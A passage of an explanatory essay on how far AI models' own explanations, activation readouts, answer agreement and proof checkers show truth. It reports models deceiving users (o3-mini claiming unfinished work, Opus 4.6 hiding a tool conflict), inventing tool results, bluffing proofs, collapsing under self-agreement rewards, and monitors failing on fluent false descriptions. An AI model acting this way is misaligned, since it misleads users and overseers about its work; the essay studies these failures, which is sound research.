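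The explanation doesn't cover every case. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to execute code by hand, exactly as written, which it couldn't do. They report that difficult requests like this frequently bring out deliberate deception in the chain of thought. A model that writes in its reasoning that it can't do the work and then tells the user it has done it is much closer to lying, because it had the relevant information when it answered. The chain of thought is better evidence here than in the hint experiments, because a written plan to mislead is hard to explain as a tidied-up account for the reader.

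### Testing an explanation by editing the prompt

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of model behaviour that researchers had not deliberately introduced. Its system, CHIVE, collects odd responses from a model and proposes causes. It then edits the prompt and samples 30 new responses to see how often the behaviour recurs.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B said that a small random-number function would return values from 2 to 9 for certain inputs, when the true range was 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

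This is strong evidence that the names caused the error. The names also look like a reason in the ordinary sense, since a function with a "max" and a "min" usually returns values between them. Other effects look more like the spilt tea. A slight rewording of a prompt can change the heroine of a story from Sarah to Anna, but nobody would call the rewording Gemma's reason for choosing Anna. Karvonen and colleagues exclude such cases from their evaluation because the effects lack a coherent mechanism. Editing a prompt can therefore establish a cause, but someone still has to judge whether that cause worked as a reason.

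Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict, from their own transcripts, whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. The models improved substantially, including on hint experiments that weren't used in training. This doesn't show that the models were introspecting, since they could have learned general facts about what influences models like themselves, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. Training models to give open-ended explanations, the kind a user would ask for, had mixed results.

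### Reading activations in plain English

If a model's own account is unreliable, an alternative is to describe its activations instead of relying on its answer. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5 with a tool called a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built the tool from two copies of the model under study, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short description. The second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

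Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to examine what Claude Opus 4.6 based an answer on. A user asked the model to do a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool ran and then returned to that figure, and a separate tracing method agreed. So Opus had a good reason for its correct answer, its own arithmetic, but let the user think the answer came from the tool. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where Opus wrote the answer, which the researchers take as a sign that it noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

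The tool confabulates too. When describing a text about Korean history, for example, it may name a source that the text never mentions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four released versions of the tool, built for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. Some of the unsupported claims may still describe the activation correctly, because an activation can encode what the model expects to come next. The descriptions also carried enough information that another model, given only a description, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

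Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, it rose as the reconstructions improved. Part of the trouble lies in the reward. If all activations have length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstruction can achieve, given a description, is

Error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description and ‖μ‖ is its length. Suppose that an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. The average is zero, so the error is 2. A description that correctly says "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but east and west also average to zero. The error is still 2, and the true statement earns nothing. Lek and colleagues designed a different reward that does credit such statements, and it slowed the growth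 in false claims.

Šekrst and Geld make a more general objection. Training rewards a description for identifying the activation, which it can do without explaining what the activation does. They imagine a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first half, so the second half could be false without reducing the reward. They compare this with chains of thought, where training has mostly rewarded the right answer whether or not the reasoning led to it.

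*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports the objection with a test. A monitor had to use the tool's descriptions to pick the true account of an activation over an alternative. It was right in all 320 comparisons when the alternative described a different activation, but only 56% to 64% of the time when the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four false claims in it (chance is 50%).

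Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some explanations by intervening on the model. In one test, Opus 4.6 was asked to name an odd number, but the prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers edited the description of the model's activations to say that even numbers earned a penalty, converted the change back into activations, and applied it to the model, which then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld answer that this shows the internal state influenced the choice, but not whether that state was a belief about rewards or something else, such as a tendency towards certain outputs. That seems right, but an explanation that has passed such a test is much better supported than one that only sounds plausible.

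The tools have so far been little help in identifying what a model's behaviour is based on. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It did no better with natural language autoencoders than with the transcript alone, and two other tools for reading activations didn't help. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would remove, but they described the feature as a cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it.

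Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, got a similar result with hints. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 questions with a mark beside the right answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then read the tool's description of a single activation and tried to tell whether the mark had caused the error. The judge's performance stopped improving early in the tool's training, and none of their changes to the tool helped much. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

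The same changes did help in other ways. A short final stage of training, which rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, made the descriptions considerably more accurate about the text. When Bazzani and Mossing applied that reward from the start, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. They also gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it quietly invented a result, much as o3 had. Some descriptions of its activations at those points contained phrases such as "mock license records", although results varied a good deal between training runs of the system that produced the descriptions.

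## Agreement among a model's answers as evidence of truth

A simple way to check a model's answer is to ask the question again and see whether the model gives the same answer. This doesn't require trusting the model's account of its reasoning or interpreting its activations. Researchers have built a family of methods on the idea that coherence is a sign of truth, and the methods often work. But a model can repeat a mistake. When Anthropic replayed its research model's deliberation about the internet, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation, so a majority vote among the replays would have given the wrong answer.

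### Voting and semantic entropy

Google researchers introduced a method called self-consistency in 2022. The model answers a question many times, choosing its tokens with enough randomness that its reasoning varies. A program then extracts the final answer from each attempt, ignores the reasoning and picks the most common answer. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, picking the most common of 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method works because a problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so incorrect attempts tend to disagree with each other.

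Voting needs short answers that a program can compare. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford published a method for whole sentences, called semantic entropy. They sampled several answers and used a language model to group those that implied one another, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They then calculated the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten split evenly between two meanings have an entropy of 1 bit. High entropy suggests that the model may be making things up. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method had an AUROC of about 0.79, compared with about 0.69 for entropy without the grouping. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would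 score 0.5.

Farquhar and colleagues looked for errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They call these confabulations, a narrower use of the word than usual. Their method doesn't detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, for instance because it learned a falsehood in training.

Disagreement is therefore easier to interpret than agreement. If two samples contradict each other, at least one is wrong, however they were produced. The contradiction is an undercutting defeater for both answers, because it shows that the model is unreliable on that question. How strongly agreement supports an answer depends on how the samples were produced, a problem philosophers have studied with witnesses rather than models.

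### Lewis's witnesses

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis considered several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may be weak evidence, and the story may be improbable to begin with. But a witness who was wrong could have told any of a huge number of stories, so the witnesses would be very unlikely to all tell the same story unless it were true. Lewis thought the argument worked only if each report had at least a little credibility by itself.

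BonJour disagreed in his 1985 book. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no witness had any credibility at the start. This claim was important to coherentists because it meant that coherence could create justification from nothing.

A small example shows who was right. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, all equally probable beforehand. Each sample from a model is right with probability *p*, and its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong answers. Two independent samples are both right with probability *p*². They give the same wrong answer with probability 9 × ((1 − *p*)/9)², which simplifies to (1 − *p*)²/9. If the two samples agree, the probability that they are right is therefore

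*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9)

When *p* is 0.4, each sample is more likely wrong than right, but if two samples agree, the probability that their answer is correct is 0.16 divided by 0.20, or 0.8. If a third sample also agrees, the probability rises to 0.96. When *p* is 0.1, the probability stays at 0.1 however many samples agree.

The likelihood ratio explains the difference. When *p* is 0.4, a sample is six times as likely to give a particular answer if that answer is right (0.4) as if it is wrong (0.6 divided by 9). The odds on the answer start at 1 to 9, and each agreeing sample multiplies them by 6, so they are 6 to 9 after one sample and 36 to 9 after two. When *p* is 0.1, the model is guessing and the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 however many samples agree.

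According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Huemer gave the first argument of this kind against BonJour in 1997, and Erik Olsson proved a more general version in 2002. Both assume conditional independence, which means that once we know the true answer, knowing one report doesn't help us predict another. Under that condition, coherence can raise the credibility of reports only if they already have some.

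William Roche defends BonJour, arguing that by a witness without credibility BonJour meant one whose report leaves the story with a probability of 0.5. Agreement between two such witnesses can be convincing, and in the ten-answer example it would raise the answer's probability to 0.9. But a report that raises an answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 already has the credibility that Lewis required. Huemer later rejected his own 1997 argument and proposed weaker definitions of independence and of lacking credibility. His new conditions allow agreement to create justification, but nobody has shown that they guarantee it.

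Independence matters as much as credibility. Suppose that *p*, the probability that a sample is right, is 0.4 and that half the time the second sample copies the first. The two now agree on the right answer with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 0.28, and on a wrong one with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.32. The probability that an agreed answer is right falls from 0.8 for independent samples to 0.28 divided by 0.60, or about 0.47, which is only slightly higher than the 0.4 for a single sample. Allan Brooks and ChatGPT also lacked independence, because each one's confidence reinforced the other's.

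### Why one model's samples share an error

Agreement between a model's samples can make an answer less credible, even though the software draws each sample separately, usually without reference to the others, and the samples may therefore seem to meet Lewis's condition. Treating agreement as evidence of truth assumes that errors fall evenly on the wrong answers, which may not be the case. Suppose that a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, because it has learned a common misconception. The probability that two agreeing samples are right is then 0.16 divided by 0.52, or about 0.31, compared with 0.40 for one sample alone.

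More samples make this worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways in which a vote can go wrong. The model's most probable answer may be false, or a small sample may happen to favour some other answer. For a question with two possible answers, they show that the chance of the second kind of error is at most

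exp(−2*m*(ρ − ½)²)

where *m* is the number of samples and ρ is the probability that a sample is right. If ρ is 0.4 and someone takes 201 samples, this is below 2%. The majority will therefore be wrong more than 98% of the time, although a single sample would have been wrong only 60% of the time. If the same model's errors had fallen evenly on nine wrong answers, voting would have made it right almost every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can generally identify a false majority without outside supervision, because a decisive majority looks equally reliable whether it is true or false.

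An observer who doesn't know whether a question triggers a misconception shouldn't treat the samples as independent. If the first sample reflects the misconception, the next probably will too, since both come from the same model. The samples are like witnesses who never spoke to one another but all read the same mistaken newspaper.

Using different models should help, but many of them have learned from much the same text. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options of a four-option question, that would happen only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even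 when they came from different companies. A 2025 paper by Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

If two models each have a 40% chance of answering a four-option question correctly, and their errors are independent and evenly spread across the wrong options, agreement raises the probability that their answer is right to 57%. If they instead choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, matching the 60% figure, agreement raises it only to 43%. Even 43% is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that one model is no more likely to be wrong when the other is, whereas both tend to get difficult questions wrong.

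### Training a model on its own majority answer

In 2025 several groups began using majority votes to train models. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on a test's questions without seeing the correct answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses and a program finds the most common answer. Training then uses 32 of the responses, with a reward of 1 for each that matches the most common answer and 0 for the rest.

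This can work well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. In further experiments, the trained model did better than a vote among the original model's answers, apparently because the votes became more accurate as the model improved. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

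This result is surprising at first because the model started with a higher score on GPQA than on AIME, but the witness model may explain it. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 12.9% accuracy is far better than guessing. GPQA questions have four options, so 29.1% is barely above chance. If errors were spread evenly over the possible wrong answers, two samples that agree would be right about 96% of the time on AIME and 34% of the time on GPQA. These figures are rough, since real errors cluster and some questions are much harder than others, but they show why a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether voting will help.

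A rise in test scores doesn't prove that the votes were accurate. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved even when the rewards were spurious, and other work suggesting that models may have memorised test questions.

With longer training, this kind of reward can make a model's accuracy collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used it to train a model on three sets of mathematics problems, then tested the model on others. On two of the sets, the model matched the best performance of one trained on the true answers. On the third, which had 17,398 problems, it at first improved about as fast as the model trained on true answers. After 400 to 600 steps its accuracy peaked and then collapsed, while its reward for agreeing with itself suddenly jumped. It had learned to write a string of nearly random tokens, followed by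 almost the same final answer to every problem.

A model rewarded only for agreeing with itself can earn the full reward by giving one answer to every question. Even before a model reaches that point, the training can entrench individual errors. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a majority reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer to a question approaches 1 whether or not that answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the mechanism. When a false answer wins the vote, responses that give it earn the reward and correct responses earn nothing, so the false answer wins the next vote by a larger margin. The share of questions with a false majority also rises sharply with difficulty, so the method is least reliable where people most need a substitute for known answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer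 Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier remedies for ignoring how false answers displace correct ones over the course of training.

Some remedies refine majority voting. *CoRE* (2026) also considers whether the responses form a coherent consensus or split into incompatible solutions. Across 42 pairings of models and benchmarks, it raised accuracy by 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for ordinary majority voting. Its advantage reached 7.5 points when the consensus was uncertain and was negligible when the majority was reliable. Wang and colleagues' method makes training more cautious when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons, but they designed it to deal with chance variation and don't expect it to correct a false majority.

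Other remedies use information beyond the current model's own votes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the reward from a second view of the data or from a source separate from the model in training, which makes the collapse less likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to answers that pass an outside check. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when performance peaks, and detecting the peak requires a small set of problems with known answers. In mathematics, a program can sometimes check every step of a proof.

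### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searches for coherence among the answers to different questions. They designed it for tasks that people can't judge reliably. It starts with a model that has been trained on a large amount of text but not trained to answer questions, and with a few thousand unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems. The aim is to label each claim true or false without outside information about which are true.

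A set of labels gets the score

U = α*P* − *I*

*P* measures mutual predictability. For each claim, the model computes the probability of that claim's label, given all the other claims and their labels. *P* is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled "true". The number α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

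There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the program searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and chooses the label that the model finds most probable given the existing labels.
3. It repairs any contradictions this causes, choosing whichever consistent labels score best.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.

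The researchers then train the model on the finished labels. On GSM8K, a model trained on ICM's labels judged solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for one trained on the true labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. When the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, ICM scored 68.0% and labels from human annotators scored 65.5%. ICM was about 80% accurate at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with about 60% for people.

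Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons for training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The grader was a scoring model based on Claude 4 Opus. It was trained with human labels, but it may still share some of the assistant's errors because both come from the same family of models.

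The information in the labels comes from what the model learned from its training text. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a preference for poems that mention the sun. The model could not have learned this preference in training, and ICM did no better than guessing. Some tasks also needed the contradiction rule. Without it, the search for helpful replies almost always ended with every claim getting the same label, which is highly predictable but useless. The collapse in Shafayat's experiment had the same cause.

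Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that much simpler methods do nearly as well as ICM. In one of these, the model labels some claims, reads its own labels as examples, and labels the claims again. They also had trouble reproducing ICM, even with the settings its creators used. On the helpfulness task, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had finished 256 examples. Knowing to stop the search at 75% would have required the true labels.

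They also found that the TruthfulQA task leaked information about the correct labels, because its consistency rule grouped the answers to each question by whether they were true or false. In one case, the rule required the model to give the same label to several contradictory claims about the biggest European city that isn't a capital. If one of them was obviously false, the model had to label the others false too. Some of ICM's success on common misconceptions may therefore have come from the leaked information.

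### Stress tests

These experiments used tasks that favour coherence. About half of the claims were true, every claim had a definite answer, and no other feature of the text stood out more than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed each of these advantages in turn. Because ICM is slow, they used the simple relabelling method in its place, along with several methods that look for a "truth" direction in a model's activations.

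In one test, the model had to tell right from wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, and the prompt mentioned that some character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. In another test, the model had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. A left-right sorting of statements can be as coherent as a true-false one, and the model apparently found it more easily.

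Most of the methods also did poorly at recognising malicious computer commands when 99% or all of the unlabelled examples were safe. Training on known answers to an easier task worked best, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the larger of two models, while no other method exceeded 0.75. This remedy wasn't dependable either, since the smaller model scored only 0.67 with it.

The last test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no factual answer. Some methods separated correct from incorrect mathematics well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed in real use, because people use these methods when they have no answers to check against. The tests used fairly small Llama models that answered without a chain of thought. Stronger models might do better,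 but the difficulty of telling truth from another coherent pattern isn't specific to small models.

### More coherence and less probability

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield pointed out that adding a claim to a set can make the set more coherent, but always makes it less probable that all the claims are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tweety, who is a bird and can't fly. These two claims fit together badly until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the two, but they can't be more probable.

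Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that we usually hear such claims from sources, whose reports are also evidence. If a third person tells us that Tweety is a penguin, that report also makes it more credible that the first two people were telling the truth. The larger set of claims, given three reports, can then be more probable than the smaller set given two. A language model likewise gains a report if it reads in a zoo's records that Tweety is a penguin. But if it makes up that detail to reconcile the other two claims, it has no new report, and Klein and Warfield's argument applies in full.

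Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved what philosophers call the impossibility results. They asked whether any numerical measure of coherence is truth conducive, meaning that a more coherent set of reports is always more likely to be true, other things being equal. They assumed that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the sources report. Even under the favourable conditions that the sources are individually credible and conditionally independent, they found that no measure is truth conducive, although Olsson's version makes an exception for measures that don't discriminate between the cases he considers.

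A simple example illustrates the idea behind Olsson's proof. Two witnesses name the same suspect, John. Each either knows who did it or picks a name at random. One version has two suspects and the other has a hundred, all equally likely to be guilty beforehand. The table gives the probability that John is guilty.

| Chance that each witness knows | Two suspects | A hundred suspects |
|---|---|---|
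| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 5% | 55% | 28% |

Under some measures, agreement on one name out of a hundred is more coherent than agreement on one out of two, because it is more striking. This more coherent testimony is also more likely to be true if the witnesses are good, but less likely if they are poor. A measure that ranked the two cases the other way would fail with good witnesses. Only a measure that gives both cases the same score avoids these failures, and it can't be used to decide which testimony to prefer.

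Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses sets of three claims and keeps their prior probability fixed, so the number of suspects can't be the whole explanation. Which of their two sets is more probable again depends on how reliable the sources are. Critics question the assumptions, especially the choice of what to hold equal. Others accept the proofs but point out that they rule out only a connection without exceptions. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually went with higher probability for nearly all the established measures of coherence. Anyone who uses coherence as evidence therefore still needs an independent estimate of how reliable the sources are.

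Computer scientists sometimes avoid the problem by defining coherence differently. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that a model assigns to them. In one of the paper's examples, 35% of people put mustard on burgers, 35% dip fries in ketchup, and 30% use mayonnaise for both. Mayonnaise is the less popular choice for each food, but using it for both is the most coherent pair of answers, because only 17.5% of people combine mustard with ketchup.

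Philosophers would hesitate to define coherence as joint probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, joint probability gives the same score to two witnesses who both name John as to a pair who say "John or James" and "John or Mary", provided that only John fits both statements. But the definition has an advantage. The most coherent set of answers is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, so whether that set is true depends on how good the model's probabilities are. Qiu and colleagues prove a version of this. They show that a guaranteed minimum for accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those that generated the data, though they point out that the best guaranteed minimum isn't necessarily the best result in practice.

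In their theory, as in Lewis's, coherence has to start from some credibility, which here comes from the model's earlier training. They also show that debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides and revise their arguments in response to each other, favours pairs of arguments that are coherent by the model's own standards. A misconception that both copies share could therefore survive the debate.

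In their small experiments, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and others that were deliberately "incorrect but convincing". A tiny model, far too weak to follow the mathematics, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each solution separately. But honest solutions to related problems helped to predict one another more than deceptive ones did. Perhaps this is because honest solutions draw on the same mathematics, while each deceptive one needs its own trick. A mistake that GPT-5 made repeatedly without intending to deceive might be just as coherent as the truth.

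In another experiment, a model with a billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems based on its other answers. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% on average after 40 rounds. Its best round averaged 46%, but identifying that round required the true answers. Early trials had sometimes collapsed onto coherent but wrong answers, so the researchers drew half of the new answers from the model's original state.

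### Holding established facts fixed

A different approach is to calculate coherence explicitly and give some claims a special status. The philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence includes a principle of data priority, which gives reports of observations some acceptability of their own. This makes the theory a weak form of foundationalism.

*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) combines Thagard's approach with language models. A model extracts the main claims from a text and gives related pairs a number from −1 (inconsistent) to 1 (consistent). An ordinary program then divides the claims into two groups, separating as many inconsistent pairs as possible while keeping consistent pairs together. The score of a division is minus the sum of the numbers for the pairs it separates. If claims *a* and *b* fit together (+1) and *c* contradicts both (−1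 each), separating *c* from *a* and *b* scores 2, while separating *b* from *a* and *c* scores 0.

The score doesn't show which group to accept, because accepting *a* and *b* and rejecting *c* is exactly as coherent as accepting *c* and rejecting *a* and *b*. This is the simplest form of the old objection about equally coherent alternatives. The program's user chooses between the groups by accepting whichever one contains an established fact.

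Huntsman tried this on the argument between Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy at the White House in February 2025. Six of the extracted claims concerned how to end the war in Ukraine. The best division put three claims in favour of diplomacy and an early ceasefire in one group. The other group contained the claim that Russia had occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and consistently broken agreements, and two claims that diplomacy had failed and that a ceasefire without guarantees was meaningless. Huntsman treated the claim about Russia's record as an established fact and therefore accepted its whole group.

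This verdict depends heavily on Russia's record, which is a reason to want guarantees but doesn't by itself refute the view that a ceasefire is easier to achieve than a full peace. The two sides were separated because a model had rated other pairs of claims as inconsistent. Anyone who started by accepting that diplomacy was the best route to peace would have reached the opposite verdict from the same graph. Two of Huntsman's other examples, a dialogue from Thucydides and a courtroom play, contain no established fact, and Huntsman leaves the user to decide which side to accept.

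Errors can also enter through the ratings. Huntsman compared GPT-4's ratings of pairs of claims with an expert's, using the evidence available to the captain of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter. He concludes that the model did better, based on the four pairs where the ratings differed most. But the expert had recognised that the claims in two of these pairs were consistent, and had scored them otherwise for technical reasons.

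To make the graphs more stable, Huntsman now asks a model for 25 to 50 and takes the median. Like voting, this removes random variation between the responses but leaves any misjudgment that most of them share. An established fact can correct such an error only if it bears on the misjudged pair. In the *Vincennes* case, a reliable observation that the aircraft was climbing would have counted against an attack, whatever numbers the model gave the other pairs.

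## Mathematical proofs and the programs that check them

In mathematics, a model can reach the truth by reasoning alone, but it can also write a fluent proof that is wrong. Voting among several attempts does little to catch these errors, because every attempt to prove a statement ends with that statement, whether or not the proof is sound.

### Fluent proofs that were wrong

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a high-school contest that requires full proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models four times on each of the six problems from 2025. For each problem, two experts with olympiad experience graded the proofs. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks.

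People who fail to solve an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models almost always claimed success. In two notable exceptions, OpenAI's o3 conceded that it couldn't give a rigorous solution. In some proofs, the models skipped a crucial step by calling it trivial, or checked a pattern on a few small numbers and asserted that it always held. They were also poor at grading such proofs. Even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while the experts gave them 0.9.

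The olympiad statements were true, but *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) asked ten models to prove 504 false statements. GPT-5-mini altered problems from 2025 competitions, using the correct solutions as a guide. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the altered statements and discarded the meaningless or obvious ones. One original problem asked for every function *f*, defined on very large whole numbers, that satisfies *f*(*xy* + *c*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) for a fixed *c*. The only solution is the function that is always zero, but the altered version asked for a proof that another exists.

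GPT-5 did best but still "proved" the false statement 29% of the time, compared with 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1. On the problems that originally required proofs, GPT-5 accepted the false version in 21.5% of cases if it had solved the original and in 47.7% if it hadn't. The risk is therefore greatest on hard problems, where a reader is also least likely to spot the mistake.

Later models write far better proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. The same study tested models on 87 false statements, which the researchers made by altering results from the abstracts of recent research papers. A model passed if it recognised that the statement was false or admitted that it couldn't prove it.

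| Model | Score on USAMO 2026 | False statements it claimed to prove | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 28% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 62% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 84% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 96% | 1.05 |

The last column gives a rough estimate of how strongly a model's claim to have a proof suggests that the statement is true. Even if Opus 4.6 claimed to prove every true statement, it would be only 1.05 times as likely to claim a proof of a true statement as of a false one, so its claim was almost no evidence of truth, like ChatGPT's praise for Allan Brooks's theory. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at olympiad proofs, yet GPT-5.4 made more than twice as many false claims, so the ability to prove theorems differs from the ability to detect a failed proof. Newer models have since replaced all four.

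A reader can learn more by working through the proof itself. But that takes an expert and a lot of time, and experts miss errors too.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives a very small example:

`theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

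The part between the colon and the `:=` is the statement, and the part after the `:=` is the proof. The proof here is `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which means that the two sides are the same once the computer has evaluated them.

Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and an operation S, which gives the next number, so 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: *a* + 0 is *a*, and *a* + S(*b*) is S(*a* + *b*). In principle, the check then goes like this:

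1. The second 2 is S(1), so 2 + 2 becomes S(2 + 1).
2. The 1 is S(0), so this becomes S(S(2 + 0)).
3. By the first rule, 2 + 0 is 2, so this becomes S(S(2)), or S(S(S(S(0)))).
4. The number 4 is also S(S(S(S(0)))), so the two sides match and Lean accepts the proof.

If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the right-hand side would have one more S than the left, and Lean would reject the proof even if a persuasive comment appeared beside it.

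Longer proofs work in the same way. Each step has to follow from the definitions, from a few basic axioms or from theorems that Lean has already checked. A fairly small program called the kernel checks the proof, so a model can guess, follow a false analogy or try many dead ends, as long as the proof it finally submits is valid. It can't get past a difficult step by calling it trivial. Lean lets a writer mark a gap with the word `sorry`, but anyone can then have Lean report that the proof is incomplete.

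### Three results from late 2026

Writing such proofs was still hard for models in the spring of 2026. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 produced formal proofs for only 17% of 41 statements from research papers. By the autumn, AI agents working for days at a time were formalising some of the longest proofs in mathematics.

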